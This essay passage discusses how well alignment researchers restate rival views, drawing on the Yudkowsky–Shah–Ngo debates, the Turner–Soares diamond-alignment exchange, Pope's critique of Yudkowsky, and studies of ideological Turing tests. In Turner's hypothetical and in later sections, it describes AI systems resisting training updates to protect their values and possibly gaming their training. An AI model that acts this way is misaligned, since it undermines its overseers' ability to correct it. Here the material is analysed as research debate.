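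The closest thing to a formal ITT in the logs came on 7 November. Soares asked Shah to pass his ITT, or Yudkowsky's, on what remains hard once people have decided to aim an AI at "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Shah answered within minutes, in his own vocabulary. He wrote that the main difficulty is getting the system to care about that target. Nobody can write the target down to train on it, and even a system trained on it might learn something else that matched it only in training. He added that nobody can interpret the networks, that developers have reasons to race, and that there will be little time.

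Soares called this "Passable" and gave one example of what was missing, the system's tendency to "kill you on the first real try if you get it wrong", though he didn't think Shah had been trying to be exhaustive. But less than an hour later, Shah suggested that this point might be the crux. He accepted that there is no second attempt at the first uncontrollable superintelligence. He mostly rejected the further claim that working on weaker, controllable systems teaches us almost nothing about that attempt, and said that if Yudkowsky and Soares believed it, their confidence in doom would make much more sense to him. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. The researchers who failed to produce strong AI over a summer in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it.

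So Soares passed Shah's answer even though it left out the claim that might have explained the disagreement. His grade was reasonable for a quick reply to a narrow question, but a mentor who recorded only the pass would have lost the most useful line of feedback.

Yudkowsky could sometimes reject a statement of his view without supplying a better one. Later in September, Ngo wrote out his own case and contrasted his explanation of why humans outstrip chimpanzees with Yudkowsky's, which he described as an extrapolation without detailed mechanisms underneath. Yudkowsky answered that he sounds confident only when he thinks he has a more detailed picture than the other person. But he said he wouldn't list what present systems lack, because a convincing and correct list would help people build dangerous AI. Ngo apologised for the inference and asked how they could move forward. In this case, a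 summariser can record that the holder claims to have further reasons, but can't restate them for a reader to weigh.

### Who may rule on what a lineage believed

Yudkowsky had called a position in Shah's draft summary implausible, and Ngo asked whether he meant that the position was wrong or that the draft had misdescribed Ngo's view. Yudkowsky said he meant the position, and that he "wouldn't have presumed" to say on Ngo's behalf whether the summary was good. Letting people judge summaries of their own views is enough when two living people are discussing a current belief, but it gives less guidance about what a school thought years ago.

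That question came up over a 2015 corrigibility paper by Soares and other MIRI researchers. Shah said the paper was meant to check whether corrigibility could be made compatible with maximising expected utility, which means always choosing the action that scores best on average by some fixed measure. Soares reworded this, and Shah tried again. Soares then said he and his colleagues had wanted to show that the apparent conflict was "merely superficial" and had failed. Shah was puzzled, because that sounded like his first version.

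Soares allowed that it might be, but said he couldn't have written Shah's sentence without contorting his thoughts. The idea of "building" a version of corrigibility felt foreign to him. Shah guessed that Soares pictured two fixed sets of behaviour and asked only whether they overlap, which leaves nothing to build. Soares agreed that this was one of the main things that had felt off. As an author, he could report an intention that a reader might not recover from the paper. But his discomfort with the wording didn't show that Shah had the content wrong, and it was informative only once Shah worked out its cause.

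A larger dispute of this kind began in October 2023, when Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher outside MIRI, published *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* on LessWrong. He read MIRI's older writing as saying that it would be hard to produce a function people could use to judge how good an outcome is by human standards. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave sensible answers to ordinary moral questions, so he thought this part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected. His argument was about a function people could consult, which requires more than a system that understands human values but might lie about them. He stressed that he wasn't accusing MIRI of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand those values.

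Yudkowsky and Bensinger were among those who disputed his reading. They thought the difficulty had always been getting an AI to care about human values, and Bensinger had argued this in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 story that people had cited against him. He wrote that the story is about how complex human values are, which matters for what an AI must be made to want, and was never about what a superintelligence could predict or understand.

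The 2021 logs predate GPT-4, so nobody wrote them to win this argument. They contain evidence for both sides, though they don't settle what the 2007 writing meant. Soares told Shah that asking an AI to work out a hard-to-name human goal had "long been the plan", and that the rest of the problem centred on pointing powerful cognition in any direction at all. That supports MIRI's account of its priorities. But one of Yudkowsky's two reasons for expecting misaligned goals was that people can't show an AI the real objective precisely and accurately. So specifying values was still part of the difficulty in 2021, even if it wasn't the main part, and a model that judges outcomes well is at least somewhat relevant to it.

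Texts are the best source for what a school said publicly and when. A founder is best placed to know what he meant, but he may misremember and has an interest in having been right, so a clarification carries more weight if he made it before the awkward evidence appeared. Current members can say what the school argues now, which may be better than what it used to argue. Dating each claim also helps here, because "MIRI wrote in 2007" and "Yudkowsky said in 2024 that he had meant" can both be accurate even if the claims that follow them differ.

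Yudkowsky and Soares published the current version of their view in September 2025 in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. Saying that they think superintelligence must always be fatal omits this condition, as Ngo did in his first summary. The mistake is more understandable here because the book's title also omits the condition.

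Clara Collier raised the historical question again in her review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She argued that the book's case relies on a sudden jump in AI abilities, an idea that earlier MIRI writing defended at length and the book largely leaves out. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need a jump. He said that however gradually AI improves, some system will be the first that could kill everyone if its makers got it wrong, and they can't rehearse that moment. Soares had found this point missing from Shah's answer. Harms is well placed to say which argument MIRI now makes, but a careful outsider can judge as well as he can whether it works without a sudden jump.

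### What a mentee could copy

Shah's best question to Yudkowsky was whether refuting a particular argument would make a big difference to Yudkowsky's overall view, or would change almost nothing because the argument was one of several independent reasons for pessimism. He received no clear answer in the published emails and fell back on the phrase "in this dialogue". A mentee should ask the same question before she spends a week on an objection.

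She can also keep a list of corrections and check each new draft against it. Ngo's list would have had two entries, "by default" and "not the main point", and he could have used it to catch much of what Yudkowsky marked in the second summary. When the holder of the view supplies a replacement sentence, she should use it and then explain it to him in her own words.

Once he accepts the draft, she should look for an apparent consequence of it that she can't believe he accepts. Shah said that his understanding of Yudkowsky's beliefs implied a "strange and unlikely" answer to his question about aliens. Either he accepts the consequence she finds, which tells her a lot about his view, or she has misread a premise.

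This takes more time from the person who holds the view than marking a page does. On the second day of his chat with Shah, Yudkowsky complained that it had left him with pending replies instead of taking up scheduled hours, and some of Shah's questions went unanswered for a long time. A mentor should schedule two or three fixed sessions and have the mentee bring her questions in order of importance.

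Soares asked Ngo for a note comparing his model of Yudkowsky's views before and after the debate. Ngo did report that his own views had moved about 15 per cent of the way towards Yudkowsky's. Most of the shift came from arguments about how hard it would be for governments and companies to coordinate. He found the arguments about consequentialism, the subject of most of the corrections, less convincing than he had expected. He thought further debate would probably run into the same underlying disagreements, and advised people to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive his conclusions and explain them in new ways. A mentee could try this on a recent result that Yudkowsky hasn't discussed, then ask someone at MIRI where her derivation first goes wrong.

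## Example: shard theory and agent foundations read each other

In October 2022 Alex Turner, who had proposed shard theory with Quintin Pope, and Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed in public about how to train an AI that makes diamonds. A few months later Pope published a long criticism of Yudkowsky. Soares and Pope each described the other school's view in order to reject it, not as a training exercise, and people who held or defended that view answered them.

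### Turner's diamond story

The problem came from agent foundations. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* sets out the original task, which is to specify a program that would create as much diamond as possible if run on an impossibly large computer. Theorists chose diamond because it is easy to define physically, and they assumed unlimited computing power to remove some difficulties and concentrate on the rest.

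Turner kept the diamonds and changed almost everything else. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022), he describes how developers might train a realistic system that makes lots of diamonds, though not necessarily as many as it could. He is only testing whether training can instil a chosen value, so the story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone. It goes roughly like this:

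1. Developers train a large model to predict data about the world, which gives it a concept of diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
2. The developers reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or other shiny white objects. This strengthens something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".
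3. The tasks get harder and come to include chess games and real mazes, but each one ends near a diamond. The simple rule grows into planning aimed at diamonds.
4. The AI becomes able to think about its own training. It realises that further updates could make it care less about diamonds, and it takes steps to prevent that.
5. Its shards settle their conflicts in what Turner calls a values handshake. The AI ends up with one stable utility function in which diamonds weigh heavily.

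The story depends on several assumptions about how values form. Turner thinks an update most easily strengthens simple rules built from concepts the network already has, so a network with a clear concept of diamonds will probably use it. For the same reason, he expects the AI to steer towards typical diamonds, so he doesn't think anyone has to define how pure a diamond must be. He assumes that during the early updates the robot knows nothing about its training, so it can't approach diamonds just to protect some other goal. He also expects that once the diamond shard is guiding the robot to rewards, each reward will strengthen that shard further, leaving rival concepts little chance to replace it.

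Turner didn't claim that all this would happen. He thought general AI was more likely to come from language models than from a robot like this one, and the first open question he listed was whether shard theory is broadly right.

### Soares's reading and Turner's reply

Soares answered on 13 October, in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (Soares, 2022). He argued that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds won't make it intelligent. Developers would have to put it in situations that require thought, and the rewards there would also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected the robot to pick up goals close to the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things.

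Once the AI can reflect, it has to resolve the conflicts among all these goals, and Soares saw no reason to expect the diamond goal to prevail. He compared it to a person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it, and who may keep only the unease after reflection. He also pointed out that the original problem requires an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, because anyone who could specify such an AI would have learned how to aim a mind at a target. He summed up Turner's plan as training the AI around diamonds, adjusting the rewards, and hoping that some care for diamonds "makes it across the gap".

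Turner recognised part of this. He agreed that the AI might learn the wrong goal and called this one of his main worries, though he thought fairly simple measures would probably prevent it. He also agreed that the outcome of reflection is sensitive in some ways and that the topic needs more serious work, perhaps a mathematical theory of coalitions among values.

But Turner rejected much of Soares's account of the plan. He replied that the chess and the mazes already required thought. Extra goals such as understanding the world didn't bother him, because he had never expected the AI to value only diamonds. Soares had written that the AI might learn to value closeness to diamonds "rather than" their presence, and Turner asked why it wouldn't be "in addition to". Soares's objection depends on "rather than", because Turner's finished AI has separate shards for acquiring, producing, seeing and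 being near diamonds, and only the lack of a strong diamond shard would ruin his story.

Soares also complained that Turner's section on reflection did almost nothing to explain how the AI would resolve its conflicts. Turner replied that the explanation was in the next two sections, where he argues that an AI that decides mainly by asking what leads to more diamonds won't choose to become one that makes fewer. Soares's summary omits this argument and has only "hope" in its place, so a shard theorist would probably reject the summary.

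Adding the argument wouldn't end the dispute, because it assumes the AI already bases its decisions mainly on diamonds when it begins to reflect. A commenter argued that the shards most closely tied to reflection, such as one for doing science or one for seeking power, could dominate the process instead. The AI might then treat its other shards as the commenter treats a craving for ice cream, as urges to plan around rather than things worth having for their own sake. This objection is difficult for Turner because his own AI has a power-seeking shard that is active in most situations.

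Soares had treated Turner's proposal as an answer to his own question, as he had with other people's plans in his survey. Turner said he had never claimed to solve the maximizer problem. He also said MIRI shouldn't have chosen that problem, because he thinks an AI that settles on a single quantity is unnatural and extremely hard to produce. In December he added a note to his post stressing that he wasn't trying to build a maximizer. Even if each could state the other's view perfectly, they would still disagree about which problem deserves attention.

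A commenter under Turner's post came closer to a restatement he could accept. The commenter noticed that Turner gives up on finding a perfect reward function but still proposes training on rewards, and asked what would stop the AI from exploiting errors in those rewards. The commenter then answered on Turner's behalf that training is path-dependent, meaning that what a network learns early affects what it learns later. Turner said the commenter seemed to have guessed his response.

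The commenter waited until then to attack the premise. They argued that each update changes a very large network only slightly, so early lessons may matter less than they do in a small one, and training may strengthen every rule that fits the rewards instead of favouring the leading one. The commenter also found it too good to be true that this quirk of training is exactly what alignment needs. Turner fairly replied that this is no reason for it to fail. But the point about size is serious, and researchers could test it by comparing small and large networks.

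Both schools also use people as evidence but draw opposite lessons. In the comments on Soares's post, one reader asked whether people will stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful, since evolution gave them many separate desires rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Somebody answered that richer and better-educated people do tend to have fewer children. The next reply was that MIRI predicts an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, a much stronger claim than smaller families would support. The two sides are asking different questions, whether a value survives and whether anything maximises it, so birth rates can't settle the disagreement.

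### Pope on Yudkowsky

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) goes through a podcast interview in order, quoting Yudkowsky and explaining each disagreement. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent and wanted to answer the specific arguments that optimists often skip. Readers can check his replies against the quotations, but quoting Yudkowsky didn't prevent Pope's clearest mistake.

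Yudkowsky had said that present AI doesn't get "smarter as you run it" the way people do. Pope replied that this was wrong because models get smarter as developers train them. When Yudkowsky asked for the strongest part of the post, Pope offered this argument and said he was pretty sure Yudkowsky was just wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses the finished model.

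Pope added the correction to his post. The correction surprised him because he had read much of Yudkowsky's writing, though he later saw that it fit some earlier statements. He argued that the corrected claim is also wrong, because developers choose to separate learning from use and some researchers have built systems that learn continuously.

In the sentence Pope quoted, Yudkowsky was comparing a running AI with people as they improve "over the course of their own lifetimes", which was a clue that the two were using different analogies. A human lifetime corresponds to training an AI in Pope's model, but to running an already trained AI in Yudkowsky's.

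The same mismatch affects their disagreement about evolution. Yudkowsky again uses evolution to argue that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. His example is ice cream, which didn't exist while people were evolving. Pope replies that evolution shapes the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and reward circuits but contains very little of what a person later learns. He compares the genome to training code and the connections in a brain to a network's weights. Someone who eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and wants more has learned what one would expect. On this account, ancient and modern people resemble two training runs on different data, so comparing them can't show how a single trained system behaves in new circumstances. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions, which he admits may not be easy.

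One defender thought Yudkowsky would explain the taste for ice cream in basically the same way. This defender took his point to be the red-exit problem, with ice cream as the case where two goals that matched on every training example favor different choices. Another said the story was about people departing from what evolution selected for, not about anything going wrong while they learn. Pope answered that he and his critic differed over what counts as training. The first defender then compared a language model's long training to evolution and its later use to a human lifetime.

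Pope explains the mechanism better. Training changes a network's weights directly, whereas evolution can't write most of a person's values into the brain, so human history is weak evidence about how often AI training will go wrong. But this doesn't answer the defender's point about examples, which applies to any learner. A mentee restating either view should first say what evolution and a lifetime each stand for. Pope did something like this in a follow-up about the sharp left turn. Before criticising the comparison, he described evolution as an outer process that built a much faster inner one, human learning.

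Pope was also careful with an unclear passage about rockets. Yudkowsky had said that anyone building a first rocket will be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if the error made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope couldn't tell whether this was about Yudkowsky's own errors or the optimists', so he gave both readings and said he preferred the first. That reading baffled him, because a pessimist who finds a mistake in his case should usually become more hopeful. A reader explained that the comparison was about the engineer, whose design will probably work worse than planned if he has misunderstood it. When a mentee is baffled that an intelligent person believes something, she should ask that person about it before writing an objection.

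Yudkowsky complained that Pope had responded to an unscripted interview for a lay audience instead of Yudkowsky's written arguments. But Pope had answered one of those arguments seven months earlier, in a post that he said drew less than 5 per cent as many comments as his new one drew in a day. Attention is a poor guide to which version of a view a mentee should restate, and the written version is usually more careful.

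### Shared words, different models

Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a mishmash of context-dependent desires. Someone who knew only this contrast would misunderstand Turner, because the AI in his story ends up with a single stable utility function. The meanings below are inferred from how Turner, Pope, Soares and Yudkowsky use the words in these exchanges, and none of the four has approved the wording.

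| Word | Shard theory | Agent foundations | A restatement that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One of several things an AI steers towards, depending on context | What a capable AI steers the world towards overall | "Turner wants an AI whose only goal is diamonds" |
| Value | An influence on the AI's present decisions | What remains after the AI has reflected | "Soares thinks a trained robot couldn't seek diamonds" |
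| Reward | An event that changes the network | An imperfect sign of what designers want | "Yudkowsky thinks an AI will want whatever its designers reward" |
| Coherence | A bargain that protects what the strongest shards care about | A resolution of conflicts that could discard the intended goal | "Turner thinks a capable AI will stay incoherent" |

The word "reward" probably causes the most trouble. Neither school expects an AI simply to adopt the objective its designers train it on, and Yudkowsky complains in the same podcast that optimising for one thing on the outside produces something else inside. Yet Pope reads one of Yudkowsky's older arguments as a claim about maximising reward. Bill Hibbard had proposed rewarding AI for human happiness, which it would recognise partly from faces, and Yudkowsky objected that it would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope replied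 that realistic agents don't simply seek to maximise their reward. That reply works if the objection is about an AI that wants reward, but it is weaker if the AI has learned to want smiles.

The schools also treat mistaken rewards differently. Turner thinks an occasional mistake only slightly weakens the diamond shard. Yudkowsky told Shah that he worries about systematic mistakes.

The next two paragraphs are the author's own translations, and neither Turner nor Soares has judged them. The first restates Turner's argument about reflection in the vocabulary of agent foundations.

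> Early in training, the system follows many heuristics that don't add up to one utility function. Suppose the most influential one ranks options by how much diamond they lead to. When the system becomes able to choose its successor, it has to use its rankings at that moment, and a successor that ignored diamonds would rank badly. So I expect its final utility function to give diamonds a lot of weight, but I'm not predicting a diamond maximizer, because I expect it to value several other things too. I'd expect much less diamond if a different heuristic had the most influence when the system made its choice.

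The second puts Soares's objection into the vocabulary of shard theory.

> A shard can determine most of an agent's decisions in training and still be outweighed when the agent reflects, because reflection is a new context that activates different shards. Solving mazes and winning at chess also strengthen shards for planning and gaining power, and those may be the most active ones when the agent thinks about changing itself. Under their influence, the agent could treat its pull towards diamonds as a habit to work around. Even if the diamond shard survives, it may have formed around something that was only correlated with diamonds in training. So I can't predict the outcome by looking at which shard was strongest during training.

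Each translation loses something. "Ranks options" makes a shard sound like a small utility maximizer, but many shards may be closer to reflexes. Soares might not accept that shards are the right units to count, since he describes them as fragments of what training rewarded. A holder could reasonably mark both phrases "partly right".

A new case would test whether a mentee can apply the models and not just repeat their wording. A commenter on Soares's post suggested training the AI while it reflects, and rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. The mentee should predict that Soares would distrust the result, since an AI able to reflect on its values may also know which answer earns the reward. She should then notice that Turner has reason to worry too, because he relied on honest updates only while the AI was too simple to know about its training.

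### Shard theory since then

Turner left the question of whether shard theory is broadly right to experiments. In 2022 he counted videos of AI agents pursuing unintended goals as weak to moderate evidence for it. The later maze network, which was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, fits the idea of several competing influences, but the network couldn't reflect on those influences. Turner also hoped that small networks would show how larger ones learn, and cited experiments in which networks of different designs learned to classify images in a similar order. But the same researchers built artificial datasets where the pattern disappeared, and learning to classify images is very different from forming values.

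Turner's 2025 revision about language models also weakens his assumption that an AI doesn't game its early updates. The robot in his story couldn't game its training because it didn't know it was being trained, whereas a language model may have read about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. That doesn't mean the model will game its training, but if it doesn't, ignorance can't be the reason. This problem affects the route to general AI that Turner thought more likely.

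Some optimists don't think they need shard theory. A commenter on the diamond post, writing after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, said other properties of people and AI systems matter more for alignment. The commenter thinks human values are simpler than Yudkowsky supposed and that training data shapes an AI's values much more than the algorithm does. In January 2025, a reader wrote that Pope's objections had strongly lowered their estimate of doom. But Pope had said most of his arguments were reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's rather than a case for a new paradigm, so the fact that they persuaded a reader is little evidence for shard theory.

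His complaint about analogies also came up again after the original exchange. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated by lengthy parables and analogies. They work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the book being wrong. A mentee who found their criticism persuasive would still have to decide separately whether training forms shards.

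On the other side, one reader of Soares's post wrote that it captured many of their own problems with shard theory and had repeatedly saved them from writing an explanation. A mentee in agent foundations could easily learn shard theory from this post. She would learn some real difficulties with the theory, but the post's summary leaves out Turner's reason for expecting the AI to keep its interest in diamonds. She should read his reply below the post before she drafts her own statement.

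## What experiments show about passing and about learning

A mentor might set the exercise to test whether a mentee understands a rival view, or to teach her something through the preparation. A mentee who already knows shard theory well could pass without learning anything, while one who fails repeatedly could learn a great deal. Researchers have mostly studied passing and learning separately, and usually with political opinions rather than technical ones.

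LessWrong's page *ideological turing tests* describes passing as a sign that someone understands the opposing ideology "on a deep level". Whether that is true depends heavily on what the judges see.

### Short statements are easy to fake

In 2019 Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols collected the data for *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 902 American partisans to each write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and promised a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements, earning up to $4 for telling real ones from fakes, and did about as well as chance.

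Readers were no better at judging statements from their own party. This weakens the usual reason for choosing people who hold a view as judges, which is that they notice mistakes outsiders miss. One statistical model sorted the fake and real statements correctly about 70 per cent of the time, so there were differences that human readers missed. Strong partisans faked the other side as well as moderates did, and having friends or family in the other party made little or no difference.

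Mastroianni's explanation is that every American hears about both parties all the time. A hundred words also leave room for only the best-known positions, so passing may show little more than that a writer knows what each party says about abortion and immigration. Few people hear about agent foundations on the news, so a short statement of an alignment view would probably be harder to fake, at least for someone who hadn't just read a summary of it.

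Mastroianni also mentions a contrary result from Mike Yeomans, who found that people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the 2010 American health insurance law. Mastroianni doesn't know whether the topic or the format explains the difference.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured agreement instead of asking readers to spot fakes. They recruited 600 people online, 100 on each side of disputes about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with these reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Under the main criterion, an imitation passed if holders of the view rated it at least as highly as the average genuine reason, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

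| Writers | Writing as | Mean rating of genuine reasons | Mean rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
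| Remain voters | Leave voters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |

These pass rates are high, although in every row holders rated the imitations slightly lower than the genuine reasons. The rates also depend on the rounding. Non-vegans gave genuine non-vegan reasons an average of 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation passed if a non-vegan felt neutral about it. Only 32 per cent of the vegans' imitations passed under a stricter criterion that required at least "agree".

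Brand and colleagues put all the reasons in the first person and removed insults before anyone rated them. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who think they will become magnetic. Raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". This editing kept tone from influencing the ratings, but a mentor would want to know if a mentee couldn't describe a view without mocking it.

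People who passed tended to think better of their opponents, though the difference was often small. Among Brexit voters, 41 per cent of those who passed denied that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 per cent of those who failed. On veganism, 58 per cent of those who passed the main criterion denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 56 per cent of those who failed it. Under the stricter criterion, the figures were 70 and 44 per cent, but much of this larger difference may come from non-vegans passing it far more often than vegans did.

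The main obstacle to applying this study to alignment is that people can agree with a reason that isn't really theirs. In the opening example, the mentee first told her colleague that he works on current models because he can run experiments on them. He replied that his critics put it that way, but he might well have ticked "somewhat agree" on a seven-point scale. Brand and colleagues asked what opponents would say because they wanted to measure familiarity with the usual reasons. A mentor also needs to know which reasons matter most and what they imply about a new case.

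### Passing as a physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has passed a much harder test. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he could discuss the physics with them over lunch.

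Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that someone can come to understand a practice through immersion in its practitioners' talk, without taking part in it. They call this interactional expertise. It is the understanding a person can show in conversation or by answering questions, not the ability to do the work. The strongest form of their hypothesis is that no purely verbal test could tell such a person from a practitioner. They didn't really believe this when they began testing it with blind people in 2007, and they were surprised that they still couldn't find the point at which it failed. They admit that the hypothesis is hard to prove or disprove, since researchers must show that those who passed had learned only from talk and that those who failed had had a full chance to learn.

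*Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported Collins's first attempt to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the method. A specialist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second specialist answered. Nine more specialists compared the answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The seven undecided specialists are better evidence than the two who were wrong, because two people guessing would both be wrong a quarter of the time.

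By 2015 he was attending only about one of the physicists' meetings a year, and he wanted to see how much he had forgotten. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions. One was about what it would mean if detectors found no signals in five years of running, although astronomers saw a supernova in our galaxy and 200 gamma-ray bursts in that time. This time nine people answered, and the markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so each person could score at most 32 points.

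| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 other physicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists put Collins close to their colleagues and well above physicists in the same department. The social scientists unfamiliar with his work gave everyone nearly the same score. This supports using people who hold a view as judges, at least when the questions are technical enough for their knowledge to matter. Being a scientist in a neighbouring field wasn't enough to judge the answers well. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark them. One marked almost at random, and the other gave the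 specialists 25, Collins 19 and the non-specialists 18. Collins found this puzzling and suspected that style had influenced the marks.

His own marking showed more about how his knowledge had become outdated. He gave himself 28 and the specialists 23, partly because he thought they had misunderstood why someone would build a detector underground. He believed the main reason was to escape changes in air density caused by wind. Physicists had accepted that view a decade earlier, but they had since found the effect small and become more worried about tiny ripples in the ground. He thought a short conversation would have brought him up to date on technical points like this.

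Collins expected to need years to relearn whom to believe. Joe Weber was controversial for his earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, and in 1996 he published a paper linking the waves to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it. The paper looked respectable to an outsider, but physicists no longer found Weber credible. A mentee working from published alignment posts has a similar problem, because she may not know which posts the school has stopped relying on without saying so. Wentworth's critic made this sort of complaint when Wentworth used an eight-year-old thought experiment to explain Christiano's views.

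Collins's results are more relevant to alignment than the political studies are, and they suggest that a theorist could understand prosaic research without training models herself. But only one person took both physics tests, and he had spent a decade immersed in the field. Gravitational-wave physicists also largely agree on the answers to technical questions, whereas two shard theorists might disagree about how a shard would behave in a new situation and so mark answers less consistently. Because the physicists' test covered shared knowledge, a mentee could also know a field this well and still misstate one of its disputed views.

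### Could someone pass by memorising?

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, argued that an ITT doesn't measure understanding well, because an ideology has a limited set of questions and answers, and someone could learn the answers without understanding them. His example was Austrian economics, a school that reasons from the axiom that humans act. He copied a dense defence of the axiom from the website of an institute that promotes the school. Smith said the passage made no sense to him, but thought he could well convince an Austrian judge by rearranging its wording, perhaps more easily than a believer who hadn't memorised the website as carefully.

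His real-world example was Alan Sokal, a physicist who got a nonsensical paper into a cultural studies journal. Readers replied that the editors said they had accepted the paper because its author was a physicist and would have rejected it from someone in the humanities. If so, Sokal convinced the editors that he was a useful ally from outside their field, which is different from passing as a member of it.

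Another reader pointed out that students can memorise answers for most exams too. A third replied that, in mathematics at least, a professor can change a question so that only a student with some deeper insight will get it right. That is probably the best answer to Smith, and Collins's question about five years of silence is an example. He could have memorised facts about supernovae and detectors, but he had to combine them to say what finding nothing would mean.

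Smith's objection does apply to a written statement with no questions afterwards, and more strongly now than when he made it, because a language model can write a fluent account of any well-known alignment view in seconds. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* mentions that its writers wrote their statements before ChatGPT made this easy. Mastroianni tried ChatGPT as a judge in May 2024, and it accepted fakes even more readily than people had. Newer models may do better, but a mentor would need to check that before using one in place of someone who holds the view.

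Smith also asked what it means to understand a logically incoherent view. For training purposes, a mentee understands such a view if she can predict what its holders will say, including where they will contradict themselves. She doesn't have to find a consistent version, which would probably be a steelman.

Smith thought people mostly invoke the ideological Turing test to make opponents adopt their terms and premises, and that this makes debates worse. But he favoured trying to understand opponents, and didn't object if imagining such a test motivated someone to do it.

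### Passing and still disagreeing

Caplan argued that it counts against a view if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. Leave and Remain voters passed at almost the same rate and still disagreed, so by this argument the Brexit results count equally against leaving the European Union and against staying in. The results could favour one side only if the two sides differed, and Brand and colleagues found no reliable difference on any of their topics, apart from non-vegans' advantage under the stricter criterion.

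Even a large difference could be misleading, because some views are easier to imitate than others. One of Smith's readers gave the example of UFOs. A believer can pass for a sceptic by saying that nobody has produced good evidence, whereas a sceptic posing as a believer may have to know a lot of arbitrary detail. Believers would probably pass more often and still believe in UFOs, and by Caplan's reasoning this would count against scepticism.

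His inference still has some force when people have understood a view, but usually not much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of researchers who fully understood a false alignment view would reject it, and that 60 per cent would also reject a true one, because of other evidence or because their own work assumes it is false. Someone who was 50 per cent confident in the view should drop to about 43 per cent after meeting one well-informed dissenter (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8)). Ten dissenters would matter far more if they had decided independently, but ten researchers from one lineage learned many of their reasons from the same few mentors.

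Passing an ITT may also hide the reason for a disagreement. Shah passed Soares's informal ITT without mentioning the claim he turned out to reject. Under Caplan's rule, his pass would count slightly against MIRI's view. A mentor learns more by asking a mentee which premise she rejects than by noting that she understood the view and wasn't convinced.

### What people learn by arguing the other side

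Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, come closest to testing how the exercise affects the person who takes it. In their study, 203 students defended either their own side or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. Some debated in an anonymous chat after 25 minutes of preparation, and others only wrote a statement. Other participants then judged who had the better argument and who was pretending. To win, a participant had to do well on both.

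Participants who defended the opposite side shifted their views towards it. Those who wrote for it shifted by 0.91 standard deviations immediately, and a shift of 0.73 remained when the researchers asked again two to six weeks later. Students who had debated for the opposite side still showed a shift of 0.50. Participants who wrote for their own side barely shifted.

People who wrote for the opposite side also felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them, but only briefly, while the warmer feelings lasted among debaters who argued the opposite side. However, Gamba and colleagues couldn't distinguish this lasting gain from the change among debaters who argued their own side, so debating itself may have produced some of it. The comparison between writing and debating is also weak, because the two writing groups had only 27 and 25 people, and the researchers ran all the debates before any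 of the writing sessions instead of assigning people to a format at random.

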